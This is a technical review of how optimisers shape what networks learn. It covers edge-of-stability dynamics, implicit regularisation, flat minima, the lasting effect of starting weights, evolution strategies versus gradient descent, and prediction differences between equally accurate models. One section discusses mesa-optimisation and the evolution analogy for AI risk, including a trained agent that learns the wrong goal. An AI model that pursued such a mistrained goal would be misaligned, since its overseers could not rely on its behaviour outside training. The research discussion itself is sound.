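Gradient descent on the whole training set usually ends up at this limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness of many networks during training. It tended to rise while it was below $2/\eta$. Once it crossed that value, the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, more widely each time, until the loss jumped. On a true parabola the swings would grow forever, but in the networks the sharpness stopped rising and hovered at or just above $2/\eta$. The loss then went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods.

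When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit of 300. Without the limit, sharpness would therefore have kept rising. In a VGG image classifier trained with almost infinitesimal steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A step size small enough to keep sharpness below the limit throughout would have required at least 16,622 steps, whereas training with a step size of 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5, took 329 steps.

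In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function and rigorously explained why gradient descent on it ends with a sharpness just below $2/\eta$. The rule is less exact for SGD, whose sharpness need not settle at any fixed value, although larger steps and smaller batches both lower it. Cohen and colleagues did not claim that flatter solutions do better on new data.

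### Adam and Muon at the edge

Adam divides each weight's step by $\sqrt{v}$, the root of its running average of squared gradients, so its limit applies to the curvature after the same division. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that this preconditioned sharpness usually settles at

$$\frac{2+2\beta_1}{(1-\beta_1)\,\eta}$$

which is $38/\eta$ for the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$. The ordinary sharpness, however, often kept rising.

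For example, suppose the step size is 0.001 and $\sqrt{v}$ is 0.01 for every weight. The limit on preconditioned sharpness is 38,000, so Adam is stable up to an ordinary sharpness of 380. If the sharpness exceeds that, the weights start to swing and the gradients grow. The larger gradients raise $\sqrt{v}$, perhaps to 0.1, which raises the limit on ordinary sharpness to 3,800. The swings then die down, and Adam can continue into a sharper region that gradient descent would have been driven away from.

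How often this happens depends on Adam's settings. With larger steps, Adam more often moved to a flatter region instead. The researchers also trained a wide ResNet to the same training loss with different settings. Smaller step sizes led to sharper solutions that did worse on new data, as did smaller values of $\beta_2$, which make $v$ respond faster. Adam also found sharper solutions than gradient descent with momentum when both took the same number of steps to reach the target loss. But momentum with a small step size could find a sharper solution than Adam with a large one.

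For Muon, the result depends on how one measures sharpness. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) extended the calculation for Adam to Muon and found that a small image classifier trained stably beyond the predicted limit. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured curvature relative to the spectral norm, the measure of length used to derive Muon's steps. This curvature levelled off near $2/\eta$ in language models with 22 million to 1 billion weights. The second paper studied Muon without momentum, so the two results are not directly comparable.

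### The penalty hidden in each step

The step size also affects the route that training takes to a minimum. With infinitely small steps, gradient descent would follow a smooth downhill curve, but real steps depart from it slightly. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derived a modified loss whose downhill curve stays closer to the real steps:

$$\tilde L(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2$$

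For the loss $w^2$, starting at $w = 1$ with a step size of 0.1, one gradient descent step reaches 0.8. Over the same time, the smooth curve for the original loss reaches about 0.819, and the curve for the modified loss reaches about 0.803.

The extra term penalises steep regions, and the penalty grows with the step size. It vanishes at an exact fit, where the gradient is zero, so it does not favour one exact fit over another. It can still affect which fit training reaches, because it changes the path training takes. Barrett and Dherin predicted that larger steps would lead to flatter minima and higher test accuracy, and found both in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They then added the penalty to the loss of a ResNet-18, which raised its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 12%. This suggests that the penalty is useful apart from any other effects of larger steps.

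The approximation works only for moderate step sizes, and the penalty does not help gradient descent escape a poor local minimum. Unlike that penalty, the corresponding term for Adam typically makes gradients harder to shrink, as measured by the sum of the absolute values of their entries, according to *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023). It can also do the opposite, depending on Adam's settings and the stage of training.

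### Noise and flat minima

The random batches in SGD make its gradients noisy, and smaller batches make them noisier. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) explains that each SGD step carries a penalty on the squared gradient of its own batch. If two batches have gradients of 3 and −3 at the same point, the full gradient and the full-batch penalty are both zero, but the average batch penalty is $9\eta/4$, where $\eta$ is the step size. This gives SGD an extra push towards points where the batch gradients agree.

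Noise can also make the stability limit stricter. Suppose the losses on two training examples share a minimum but have curvatures of 0 and 30. Their average curvature is 15, so full-batch gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 converges. SGD with one example per batch stays still when it draws the first example and doubles its distance from the minimum when it draws the second, so it cannot settle there.

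The idea that flat minima generalise better goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. One intuition for it is that the loss landscape for new data is a slightly shifted version of the training landscape. If the minimum shifts by 0.1, the loss at the trained weights rises by 0.01 if the curvature is 2, but by 1 if the curvature is 200. On this view, noise improves generalisation by keeping SGD out of sharp minima.

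Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that rescaling a network can change its sharpness without changing its function. For example, the one-unit network $a\max(wx,0)$, with an input and target of 1, has a sharpness of 2 at $w=a=1$ and about 100 at $w=10$, $a=0.1$. Sharpness alone therefore cannot explain how well a network generalises.

Adaptive sharpness is meant to avoid this problem by measuring how much the loss rises when the weights change in proportion to their size. Čović and colleagues compared it with the generalisation gap, the difference between training and validation accuracy, in 64 CIFAR-10 runs for each of SGD, Adam and Muon. With a fixed step size, the correlation within each optimiser was between 0.45 and 0.69. Adaptive sharpness was a poor predictor of the gap across optimisers. Muon's average sharpness was 0.82, compared with 2.06 for SGD and 1.93 for Adam, but its gap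 was not correspondingly smaller.

When the step size decreased during training, as it usually does in practice, the correlation within optimisers disappeared and Muon's solutions became the sharpest of the three. All three optimisers also produced more accurate networks with this schedule. Andriushchenko and colleagues were similarly sceptical in 2023, when they found that adaptive sharpness correlated more strongly with settings such as the step size than with generalisation.

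Some optimisers are designed to find flat regions. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) takes a small step uphill, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. If the uphill step has length $\rho$, this approximately minimises $L + \rho\lVert\nabla L\rVert$, which resembles Barrett and Dherin's modified loss but lets the user set the penalty separately from the step size. Pascanu and colleagues cite SAM as an optimiser designed for better generalisation rather than speed. Given the objections above, SAM's success is weak evidence that flatness itself improves generalisation.

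### Whether training needs the noise

In 2022 Geiping and colleagues matched SGD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 using full-batch training with explicit regularisation. Minibatch noise is therefore not necessary for good generalisation on that task, although it may provide a similar benefit to explicit regularisation with less computation.

Later results suggest that small batches help partly by moving the weights further, not only by adding noise. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs. For networks with small starting weights, raising the batch size from 16 to 256 lowered plain SGD's final validation accuracy from 89.0% to 84.1%. With momentum, accuracy fell only from 88.9% to 88.0%. The larger batches gave one-sixteenth as many steps, but momentum of 0.9 makes each gradient's total effect about ten times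 larger. Much of plain SGD's loss of accuracy may therefore have come from moving the weights less, rather than from less noise.

### How long the starting point matters

A model with two weights shows why the starting point can have a lasting effect. The model predicts $abx$ and is trained on one example whose input and target are both 1. Gradient descent changes $a$ in proportion to $b$, and $b$ in proportion to $a$. With tiny steps, this keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant, so a start at (3, 1) leads to about (2.85, 0.35). From the same start, sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, changes both weights by equal amounts and ends at about (2.41, 0.41), reducing $a^2-b^2$ from 8 to about 5.7. Both endpoints give the same function here, but in larger networks such differences in the weights can affect predictions.

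Das and colleagues measured how the scale of the starting weights affects test accuracy. They tried 25 scales, from 0.1 to 2.5 times a standard one, with five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds, for a total of 6,250 runs. From each run they kept the network with the lowest validation loss. They then averaged test accuracy over the seeds and took the difference between the best and worst starting scales.

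With plain SGD and a batch size of 128, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest starting scale to 58.6% at the largest, though all these networks classified at least 99.5% of the training images correctly. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 hardly changed this gap. The table shows how the gap, in percentage points, depended on the settings.

| Optimiser and settings | Batch size 16 | Batch size 128 |
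|---|---|---|
| SGD, step size 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| SGD, step size 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, step size 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, step size 0.01, with a penalty on squared weights | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, step size 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

AdamW and Muon behaved like Adam, with differences of 4.7 and 4.0 points at a batch size of 128. Adam had no weight decay, so decay cannot explain its result. But all five optimisers in the main experiment used an initial step size of 0.001, which is common for Adam and low for SGD. Well-tuned SGD, with a step size of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered training images, showed no difference between the smallest and largest starting scales at a batch size of 128. It also reached 94.2% test accuracy, the highest in the study.

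Das and colleagues explain the pattern by adding up a different quantity over all the training steps for each source of change:

- $\eta^2/b$ for plain SGD, where $b$ is the batch size
- $\eta\lambda$ for a penalty on squared weights of strength $\lambda$
- $\eta$ for Adam and similar optimisers

The starting scale matters less as these sums grow. With a step size of 0.001 and a batch size of 128, the sum for SGD is about 0.0007 after 300 epochs and only 0.012 after 5,000. With a step size of 0.01 and a batch size of 16, it reaches 4.7 in 300 epochs. The formulas come from simplified models, and Das and colleagues use them to organise their results rather than as a proven law for ResNets.

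Their measure covers only how the scale of the starting weights affects test accuracy, so a difference of zero does not mean that every starting point leads to the same function.

### Separating the algorithm from its settings

How much the starting scale matters depends mostly on the settings, since with SGD it can make a difference of 26.5 points or none at all. Settings also strongly affect sharpness, because larger steps lead to flatter solutions with both gradient descent and Adam. The update rule determines what happens at the stability limit, where Adam can shrink its steps along a sharp direction but gradient descent with a fixed step size cannot. It also determines how each step divides movement among the weights, which causes the norm-based biases.

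Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, tried to separate the two kinds of effect by comparing runs at equal training loss instead of after equal time. They varied the step size and the power of $v$ by which Adam divides. A power of ½ gives Adam, and a power of 0 gives something close to momentum. In controlled experiments, most effects of the step size disappeared at equal loss, but the power still changed how updates were distributed among the weights. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the power also changed which images the network found hardest to classify.

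Some effects of step size remain even when training loss is equal. The wide ResNets that Adam trained with different step sizes all reached the same training loss but differed in sharpness and in performance on new data. A comparison that uses only one step size for each optimiser therefore cannot show whether a difference comes from the update rule.

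## Evolutionary search compared with gradient descent

Gradient descent, Adam and Muon use the gradient of the loss, while evolutionary search uses only the scores of randomly changed networks. Even so, some kinds of evolutionary search follow almost the same path as gradient descent.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

Evolution strategies (ES) are an old family of methods. In 2017 Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a simple version could compete with gradient-based methods at video games and simulated robot control. It keeps one set of weights $\theta$ and tries to raise a reward $R(\theta)$, such as a game score or the loss with its sign reversed. Each round has three steps:

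1. Draw $N$ noise vectors $\epsilon_i$, whose entries are independent standard Gaussian numbers.
2. Measure the reward $R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)$ of each changed network, where $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes.
3. Multiply each noise vector by its reward, average the results, and move $\theta$ in that direction.

This works because the average estimates a gradient. Let $J(\theta)$ be the average reward of the changed networks:

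$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big] = \int R(z)\,\pi(z\mid\theta)\,dz$$

Here $\pi(z\mid\theta)$ is the Gaussian density centred on $\theta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only this density depends on $\theta$, so we can differentiate $J$ without differentiating $R$. The gradient of $\ln\pi$ is $(z-\theta)/\sigma^2$, which equals $\epsilon/\sigma$. Therefore

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \int R(z)\,\pi(z\mid\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi(z\mid\theta)\,dz = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big] \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^N R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

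Suppose the reward is $5+2w$, the current weight is 0 and $\sigma$ is 0.1. Noise values of 1 and −1 give rewards of 5.2 and 4.8. Multiplying each reward by its noise value and averaging gives 0.2, and dividing by $\sigma$ gives 2, the correct slope. The 5 cancels because the two noise values sum to zero. Random draws don't sum to exactly zero, but *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) shows that the resulting error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

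ES can pass its gradient estimate to any update rule, often Adam. With Adam, ES replaces the calculation of the gradient, but Adam still determines how far each weight moves.

### Climbing a smoothed landscape

ES climbs $J$, the average reward in a cloud of networks around $\theta$, and this can have different peaks from $R$. Take a reward with a tall, narrow peak at 0 and a lower, broader one at 3:

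$$R(w) = 2e^{-50w^2} + e^{-(w-3)^2/2}$$

| Weight | Reward | Average reward, $\sigma=0.01$ | Average reward, $\sigma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Starting from 0.2, small steps up the plain gradient lead to the narrow peak. ES with $\sigma=1$ and many samples moves the other way and ends at about 2.98. When such a wide spread of samples is centred on the narrow peak, most of them land outside it, so their average reward is low.

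For small $\sigma$, the average loss in the cloud is approximately

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(\theta)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,H$ is the sum of the loss's curvatures along all the weights. ES therefore has a built-in preference for flat regions. On a perfect bowl the curvature is the same everywhere, so the extra term has no effect on the direction of the gradient. Unlike the squared-gradient penalty that Barrett and Dherin derived for gradient descent, it does not vanish at an exact fit, so ES can keep moving after the data are fitted.

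The model $ux_1+v^2x_2$ from the previous section shows how this can change the function learned. Its training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 9. At the exact fit $u=0$, $v=3$, the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stays there. ES with $\sigma=0.1$ has an average loss of 0.185 at that point, and with enough samples it drifts to $u=8.99$, $v=0$, where its average loss is 0.005. For the new input (1, 0), the gradient descent solution predicts 0 and the ES solution predicts 8.99.

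### Robustness to changes in the weights

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, studied this preference in landscapes with two weights. In one, a hole of zero reward replaced the top of a hill. With $\sigma=0.16$, ES settled in the middle of the hole, because many of the perturbed weights it sampled lay on the high ground around it. With $\sigma=0.002$, ES stopped at the edge, much as gradient ascent did.

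The smoothing helped only on some landscapes. Wide clouds passed over a series of small local peaks that trapped gradient ascent, but they could not follow a ridge that narrowed as it rose. A wide cloud crossed a gap of zero reward only when there was higher ground beyond it, whereas gradient ascent with enough momentum went over the edge either way.

Lehman and colleagues then trained networks with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk. They compared ES with TRPO, a gradient-based method for learning from rewards, and with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of networks and produces the next generation from the best. They took ten networks from each method, all with a reward of about 6,000, and added random noise to the weights 1,000 times. When the noise was as large as that used to train ES, the ES networks kept significantly more of their reward than the others.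 The genetic algorithm's networks were less robust even to the much smaller noise used in their own training.

ES had optimised for exactly this noise, so its advantage is unsurprising, but the experiment shows that networks with equal reward can lie in quite different parts of weight space. Some of the difference may come from weight size, because the same noise disturbs small weights proportionally more. Lehman and colleagues left open whether networks that are robust to weight changes are also robust to anything else, such as a noisy environment.

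### How closely the gradients agree in practice

When $\sigma$ is small, the smoothing is negligible and ES differs from gradient descent mainly in its sampling noise. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured this noise on MNIST with a network of 3,274,634 weights. At each update, they compared the exact gradient on a batch of 50 images with the ES estimate on the same batch, which used 10,000 perturbed copies of the network and $\sigma=0.002$.

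The average correlation was 3.9%, compared with 39% between the exact gradients on two different batches. Yet after 2,000 updates ES reached 96.99% test accuracy, against 98.69% for SGD.

A correlation of 3.9% is low, but it is much higher than the 0.06% or so typical of two random directions in a space this size. The errors also point in a new direction at each update, so they partly cancel. If the true gradient kept its direction for 2,000 updates of length one, the useful parts would add up to 78 and the random parts to only about 45.

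Zhang, Clune and Stanley also added random noise to exact gradients until the correlation matched that of ES. The resulting learning curve was almost identical to the ES curve, including the small fluctuations caused by the choice of batches. They used the same noisy gradients to predict that a correlation of 20% would give 98.99% accuracy after 40,000 updates, compared with 99.11% for SGD. ES needed about 274,000 changed networks per update to reach that correlation. This is strong evidence that ES with small $\sigma$ behaves like noisy SGD on an easy image task, but they compared only accuracy, not individual predictions.

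### Mutation with selection

ES combines information from all the changed networks, including the bad ones. A simpler method changes one network at random and decides whether to keep the change. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that this too approaches gradient descent as the changes, or mutations, shrink. Their procedure adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. If the loss changes by $\Delta L$, it accepts the mutation with probability

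$$\min\left(1, e^{-\beta\Delta L}\right)$$

and otherwise restores the old weights. A mutation that lowers the loss always survives, while $\beta$ controls how often a harmful one does.

The mutations themselves have no preferred direction. For a small mutation, the probability of rejection is roughly $\beta$ times the increase in loss, so the procedure removes the steepest uphill moves most often. The moves that remain have a downhill average. Whitelam and colleagues showed that the weights follow

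$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\nabla L(\theta) + \xi(t)$$

where time $t$ counts mutations and $\xi$ is white noise with variance $\sigma^2$ per step. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$ plus noise.

Suppose there is one weight, the slope is a constant 2, $\beta$ is 10 and $\sigma$ is 0.01. Each mutation moves the weight downhill by 0.001 on average, with random variation of about 0.01. After 100 mutations, the total drift and the variation are both about 0.1. After 10,000, the drift is 10 and the variation is 1. Smaller mutations slow the growth of both, but only a larger $\beta$ reduces the variation over a given distance of drift.

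If the procedure accepts no harmful mutations at all, the result is

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert} + \eta(t)$$

where $\eta$ has variance $\sigma^2/2$. The average step now has a fixed length, whatever the size of the gradient. In this case, smaller mutations do make the path less noisy: on a constant slope, reducing $\sigma$ a hundredfold cuts the variation over a fixed distance tenfold.

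The proof assumes that the loss depends only on the weights, so the same weights always get the same score, and that mutations are small enough for the loss to be almost linear across them. The proof applies to any architecture.

Whitelam and colleagues tested the result on networks learning a sine curve. In one test, the network had eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, and the search accepted no harmful mutations. Individual runs scattered around the gradient descent solution, but the average of each weight over 100 runs matched its gradient descent value almost exactly. In another test, with a single hidden layer and $\beta=1{,}000$, individual runs bore little resemblance to gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs was still close to it.

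They infer that the networks will also generalise in the same way. This follows for the averaged network, but a user of the method would normally keep the network from a single run. Averaging also works only while the runs stay close together. If they ended in different basins, their average might not be a solution.

In the long run, the two methods can differ even with small mutations. Gradient descent stops at a minimum, whereas mutation with finite $\beta$ keeps changing the weights. Given enough time, it visits weight settings in proportion to $e^{-\beta L}$. Solutions with equal loss then appear in proportion to their volume in weight space, as they do in random sampling.

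### Where the correspondence breaks down

The more weights a network has, the smaller its mutations need to be. Suppose the loss is bowl-shaped, equal to half the sum of the squared weights, and a network with a million weights starts at a total distance of 1 from the minimum. A mutation with $\sigma=10^{-7}$ lowers the loss 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected for a linear loss. With $\sigma=10^{-6}$ this falls to 31%, and with $\sigma=0.001$ it is practically zero, because a random step that large in so many directions almost always leads up the sides of the bowl.

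Lehman and colleagues note that genetic algorithms also tend to favour robust solutions if mutation rates are high and the best network does not pass unchanged into the next generation. Under these conditions, a network on a narrow peak has few good offspring. The robustness is a side effect of selection, whereas ES optimises for it directly.

Many genetic algorithms also use crossover, which builds a child from parts of two parents. The child may be far from both, so the gradient at either parent is of little use for predicting the child's loss. For example, the two networks described earlier compute the absolute value of their input with the same two ReLU units, which have incoming weights 1 and −1, but in opposite orders. If these networks are the parents, a child that takes its first unit from one and its second from the other can have two incoming weights of 1. It then outputs zero for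 every negative input and twice the correct value for every positive one, so it is correct only when the input is zero.

Evolutionary search with a population differs further from gradient descent, even without crossover. Members of a population compete, so a mutation's survival depends on both its own loss and the others' scores. A population can also occupy both sides of a gap that a single small-step search could not cross. Whitelam and colleagues exclude interacting populations from their result for this reason, along with methods that change a network's structure. Adding a unit creates new weights, and the gradient on the old weights cannot be used to decide whether to add it.

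Novelty search rewards behaviour that differs from what it has already found, rather than a lower loss. Nothing therefore makes it follow the loss gradient, even when its mutations are small. Visitors to the Picbreeder website also evolved networks without a fixed target, by choosing pictures they liked.

### Evolving the starting weights

In biology, evolution shapes an animal that then learns for itself. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, compared three procedures to separate these processes:

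- Gradient descent trained a network from random weights.
- A genetic algorithm mutated the weights and bred from the three best networks, without crossover.
- "Evolutionary conditioning" briefly trained each network by gradient descent and selected the ones that did best afterwards. Their offspring inherited the weights from before that training, with mutations.

The third procedure selects starting weights for how well they learn, because each generation discards what its networks have learned.

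On one task, the networks learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. With both gradient descent and the genetic algorithm, the networks' hidden activity first separated plants from animals, then groups such as birds and fish, and finally individual items. Under evolutionary conditioning, all these distinctions appeared together, while the loss before any training stayed flat or rose.

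The conditioned networks nevertheless learned much faster. Gradient descent took an average of 1,597 epochs to reach the target loss from unconditioned starting weights, compared with 148 from weights conditioned for 4,000 generations. The order of learning also changed. After a few generations of conditioning, gradient descent still learned the broad categories first. After more generations, it learned the two broadest levels in a single stage, and by the end of conditioning there was no clear order.

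Achieving this saving took 40 million epochs of training, because each of the 4,000 generations trained 100 networks for 100 epochs. Midler and Pan Vazquez also tested the networks on the task used to select them, so the result does not show a general improvement in learning. Part of the result may come simply from larger starting weights, which can speed up learning and blur its stages by themselves. The original weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Without selection, this noise would accumulate to a standard deviation of about 0.63 over all the generations. Comparing the evolved weights with random weights of the same size would test this explanation.

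On a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, gradient descent (here with Adam) and the genetic algorithm both achieved perfect scores. When Midler and Pan Vazquez gave the trained networks 10,000 random states, the two methods produced different distributions of actions, though the networks usually pushed the cart in the same direction. In about 80% of those states, the pole was tilted beyond the angle that ends an episode, so the comparison mostly concerns unfamiliar inputs. Midler and Pan Vazquez repeated the sampling of states but not the training, so there is no baseline for how much networks trained by the same method differ from one seed to another.

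### From biological evolution to trained AI systems

Arguments about AI safety often use evolution as an example of what training might produce. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when a training process (the base optimiser) would create a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for actions that score well on some internal objective. That objective could differ from the one used in training.

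Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an example of a base optimiser. To a first approximation, evolution selects for inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. It produced humans, who plan towards their own goals and may decide not to have children. The researchers present this as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, proof that one optimiser can produce another with different goals, but they do not expect the analogy to withstand close scrutiny.

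The table separates two differences in the analogy: the search rule, and whether the search sets a system's final weights or the starting point for its later learning.

| Search rule | Searches the final weights | Searches what later learning starts from |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Ordinary training | Gradient-based meta-learning |
| Mutation and selection | Genetic algorithms, ES | Evolutionary conditioning, biological evolution |

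Hubinger and colleagues give little importance to the search rule and more to what is searched. They class both gradient descent and genetic algorithms as local search, which improves a system step by step and can miss a good solution surrounded by bad ones. Evolution, however, selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, and this favours compact designs. A general ability to search for good actions is a compact way to produce complex behaviour, so evolution may have favoured mesa-optimisers in a way that direct training of weights does not.

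Quintin Pope's *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) uses this difference to argue against comparing AI training to evolution. Genes build a brain's learning process and reward circuitry, and a person's values then form through experience. Pope argues that once we know the learning process, the reward circuitry and the environment, we can learn nothing more about that person's values from evolution. SGD adjusts an AI system's weights directly, so he considers learning within a human lifetime a better comparison. He adds that evolution could not have made our ancestors value genetic fitness, because none of them had the concept, which left selection no variation to act on.

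This makes human indifference to genetic fitness weaker evidence about the likely goals of AI systems, but it does not show that those goals will match the training objective. Pope says that humans are not aligned with their own reward circuitry either. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them maximum reward but killed a family member.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) disputes an argument for the "sharp left turn", a predicted sudden jump in AI capabilities that would make existing safety methods fail. Supporters of the prediction point out that human abilities grew explosively while evolution barely changed the brain. Pope argues that this growth came from easing a bottleneck peculiar to evolution, which is that almost everything a brain learns disappears at death. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates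 in a 20-year generation, and culture let people pass on some of that learning. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, he estimates, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times faster than through genes. Developers do not train AI systems by running billions of learning steps and deleting the result before each outer update, so AI training has no such bottleneck to remove. Pope still thinks that rapid progress could come from AI systems doing AI research.

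He also disputes the comparison between ancestral and modern humans. People today have learned in the modern environment from birth, rather than learning in the ancestral environment and then moving to a new one. They therefore resemble a network trained from scratch on new data more than a trained network given unfamiliar inputs.

The critics dispute different steps of the argument. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that explaining one episode does not make evolution irrelevant as evidence, and that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. Pope replied in the comments on that post that we learn nothing useful from similar outcomes if their causes are completely different. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* challenges his claim that only genes passed information between generations before human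 culture. Many animals learn from one another, such as birds that copy songs. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* rejects the premise that evolution failed, because human intelligence has enormously increased the number of copies of human genes in the world. That answers the claim that humans do badly by evolution's measure, but not the claim that they have goals of their own.

The correspondence that Whitelam and colleagues proved is between two search rules applied to the weights of one network. Biological evolution searches genomes, in populations, with crossover, so the proof does not support the analogy. The experiment on plants and animals also suggests that this difference matters, though on a very small scale. Replacing gradient descent with mutation left the order of learning unchanged, but searching for starting weights altered it.

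A trained system could have the wrong goal whether its weights came from gradient descent or from mutation and selection. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It could learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and both earn full reward in training. The two goals lead to different behaviour only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

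## Equal test error with different predictions

Test error measures how far a network's answers are from the truth, but two networks can be equally wrong in different ways. Suppose two forecasting models have the same mean squared error $E$, and their errors on individual examples have a correlation of $\rho$ (measured around zero). The mean squared difference between their predictions is then

$$D^2 = 2E(1-\rho)$$

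With a correlation of 0.99, $D$ is about 14% of the typical error, $\sqrt{E}$. Networks with equal test error make identical predictions only if the correlation is exactly one.

### How to compare two learned functions

Looking only at test error can hide a difference between two optimisers. Looking only at predictions can blame the optimiser for a difference that has another cause. A sound comparison therefore needs several steps:

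1. Tune each optimiser separately, because settings that suit one may be poor for another.
2. Check that the tuned networks have about the same test error. Otherwise their predictions may differ only because one network is better.
3. Train the networks from the same starting weights, on the same batches in the same order.
4. Measure how much their predictions differ on the same held-out inputs.
5. Compare this difference with the seed baseline.

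For step 2, a better test is whether the difference in average error lies within a tolerance chosen beforehand. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough to show equal error, because a large difference can go undetected with only a few noisy runs.

### Forecasting the volatility of shares

Cortesi and colleagues followed most of these steps. Their networks used a share price's swings over the previous 100 days to predict how much it would swing the next day. The data covered companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, from 2000 to 2024.

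They used SGD, Adam and Muon to train four architectures: a fully connected network (MLP), a convolutional network (CNN), a transformer and an LSTM, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. They tuned the step size and weight decay for each of the 12 combinations of architecture and optimiser, trained each combination with 13 random seeds and compared predictions on 564,795 held-out observations.

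The average squared errors were between 57% and 59% of the target's variance, so every network left more than half the variation unexplained. In 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations, the difference in average error was not statistically significant. For 31 pairs, Cortesi and colleagues could show that the errors were equivalent to within 0.005, or about 1% of the error. They describe this tolerance as exploratory because it was one of five they tried.

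The table shows how far apart the predictions of Adam and Muon networks were. As before, $R$ is the distance between the two optimisers divided by the average of their within-optimiser distances, and the stricter ratio uses the larger of those two distances instead of the average. The last column gives the stricter ratio when both optimisers use the same starting weights and data order.

| Network | Within Adam | Within Muon | Adam to Muon | $R$ | Stricter ratio | Paired ratio |
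|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.0400 | 0.0119 | 0.0539 | 2.08 | 1.35 | 7.8 |
| CNN | 0.0475 | 0.0364 | 0.0580 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 1.8 |
| LSTM | 0.0477 | 0.0519 | 0.0693 | 1.39 | 1.33 | 1.3 |
| Transformer | 0.0461 | 0.0505 | 0.0545 | 1.13 | 1.08 | 1.0 |

All four values of $R$ were significantly above one, but the transformer's was not under the stricter ratio. Comparisons with SGD were often less clear because SGD runs varied so much. For the LSTM, the average distance between Adam and SGD runs was 0.0899, less than the 0.1073 between two SGD runs.

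Cortesi and colleagues got a clearer result from the paired test, in which they trained each combination from three sets of starting weights and kept the order of the data fixed. In 11 of the 12 comparisons between optimisers, changing the optimiser moved the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as far as changing the starting weights. In the other, between Adam and Muon on the transformer, the two distances were almost equal, at 0.0315 and 0.0311.

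Across the 12 comparisons, the predictions differed by 5 to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7%. For example, the MLPs trained with SGD and Adam both had typical errors of about 0.627, with a difference of 0.00002, but their predictions differed by 0.0593.

The ratio of 7.8 exaggerates the optimiser's effect relative to the ordinary seed baseline. In the paired test, the distance between Adam and Muon MLPs was 0.0548, almost the same as in the table. The ratio rose because the distance between repeated Adam runs fell from 0.0400 to 0.0070 or less. These runs used the same data order, so the new baseline excluded any variation from shuffling the data.

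The tuned settings also differed. The MLP used a weight decay of 0.91 with Muon and 0.01 with Adam, so the update rule may not explain all of the difference in predictions. Muon's strong weight decay may also help explain why its runs were so alike.

### The effect on trading

Cortesi and colleagues also estimated how much each past day contributed to the forecasts. LSTMs trained with Adam relied mostly on recent days, while those trained with Muon also gave substantial weight to earlier days.

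To see whether such differences affect decisions, they used the forecasts to build portfolios. Each day they sorted the shares into five groups by predicted volatility and held equal amounts of every share in a group. Turnover is the fraction of a portfolio that changes from one day to the next.

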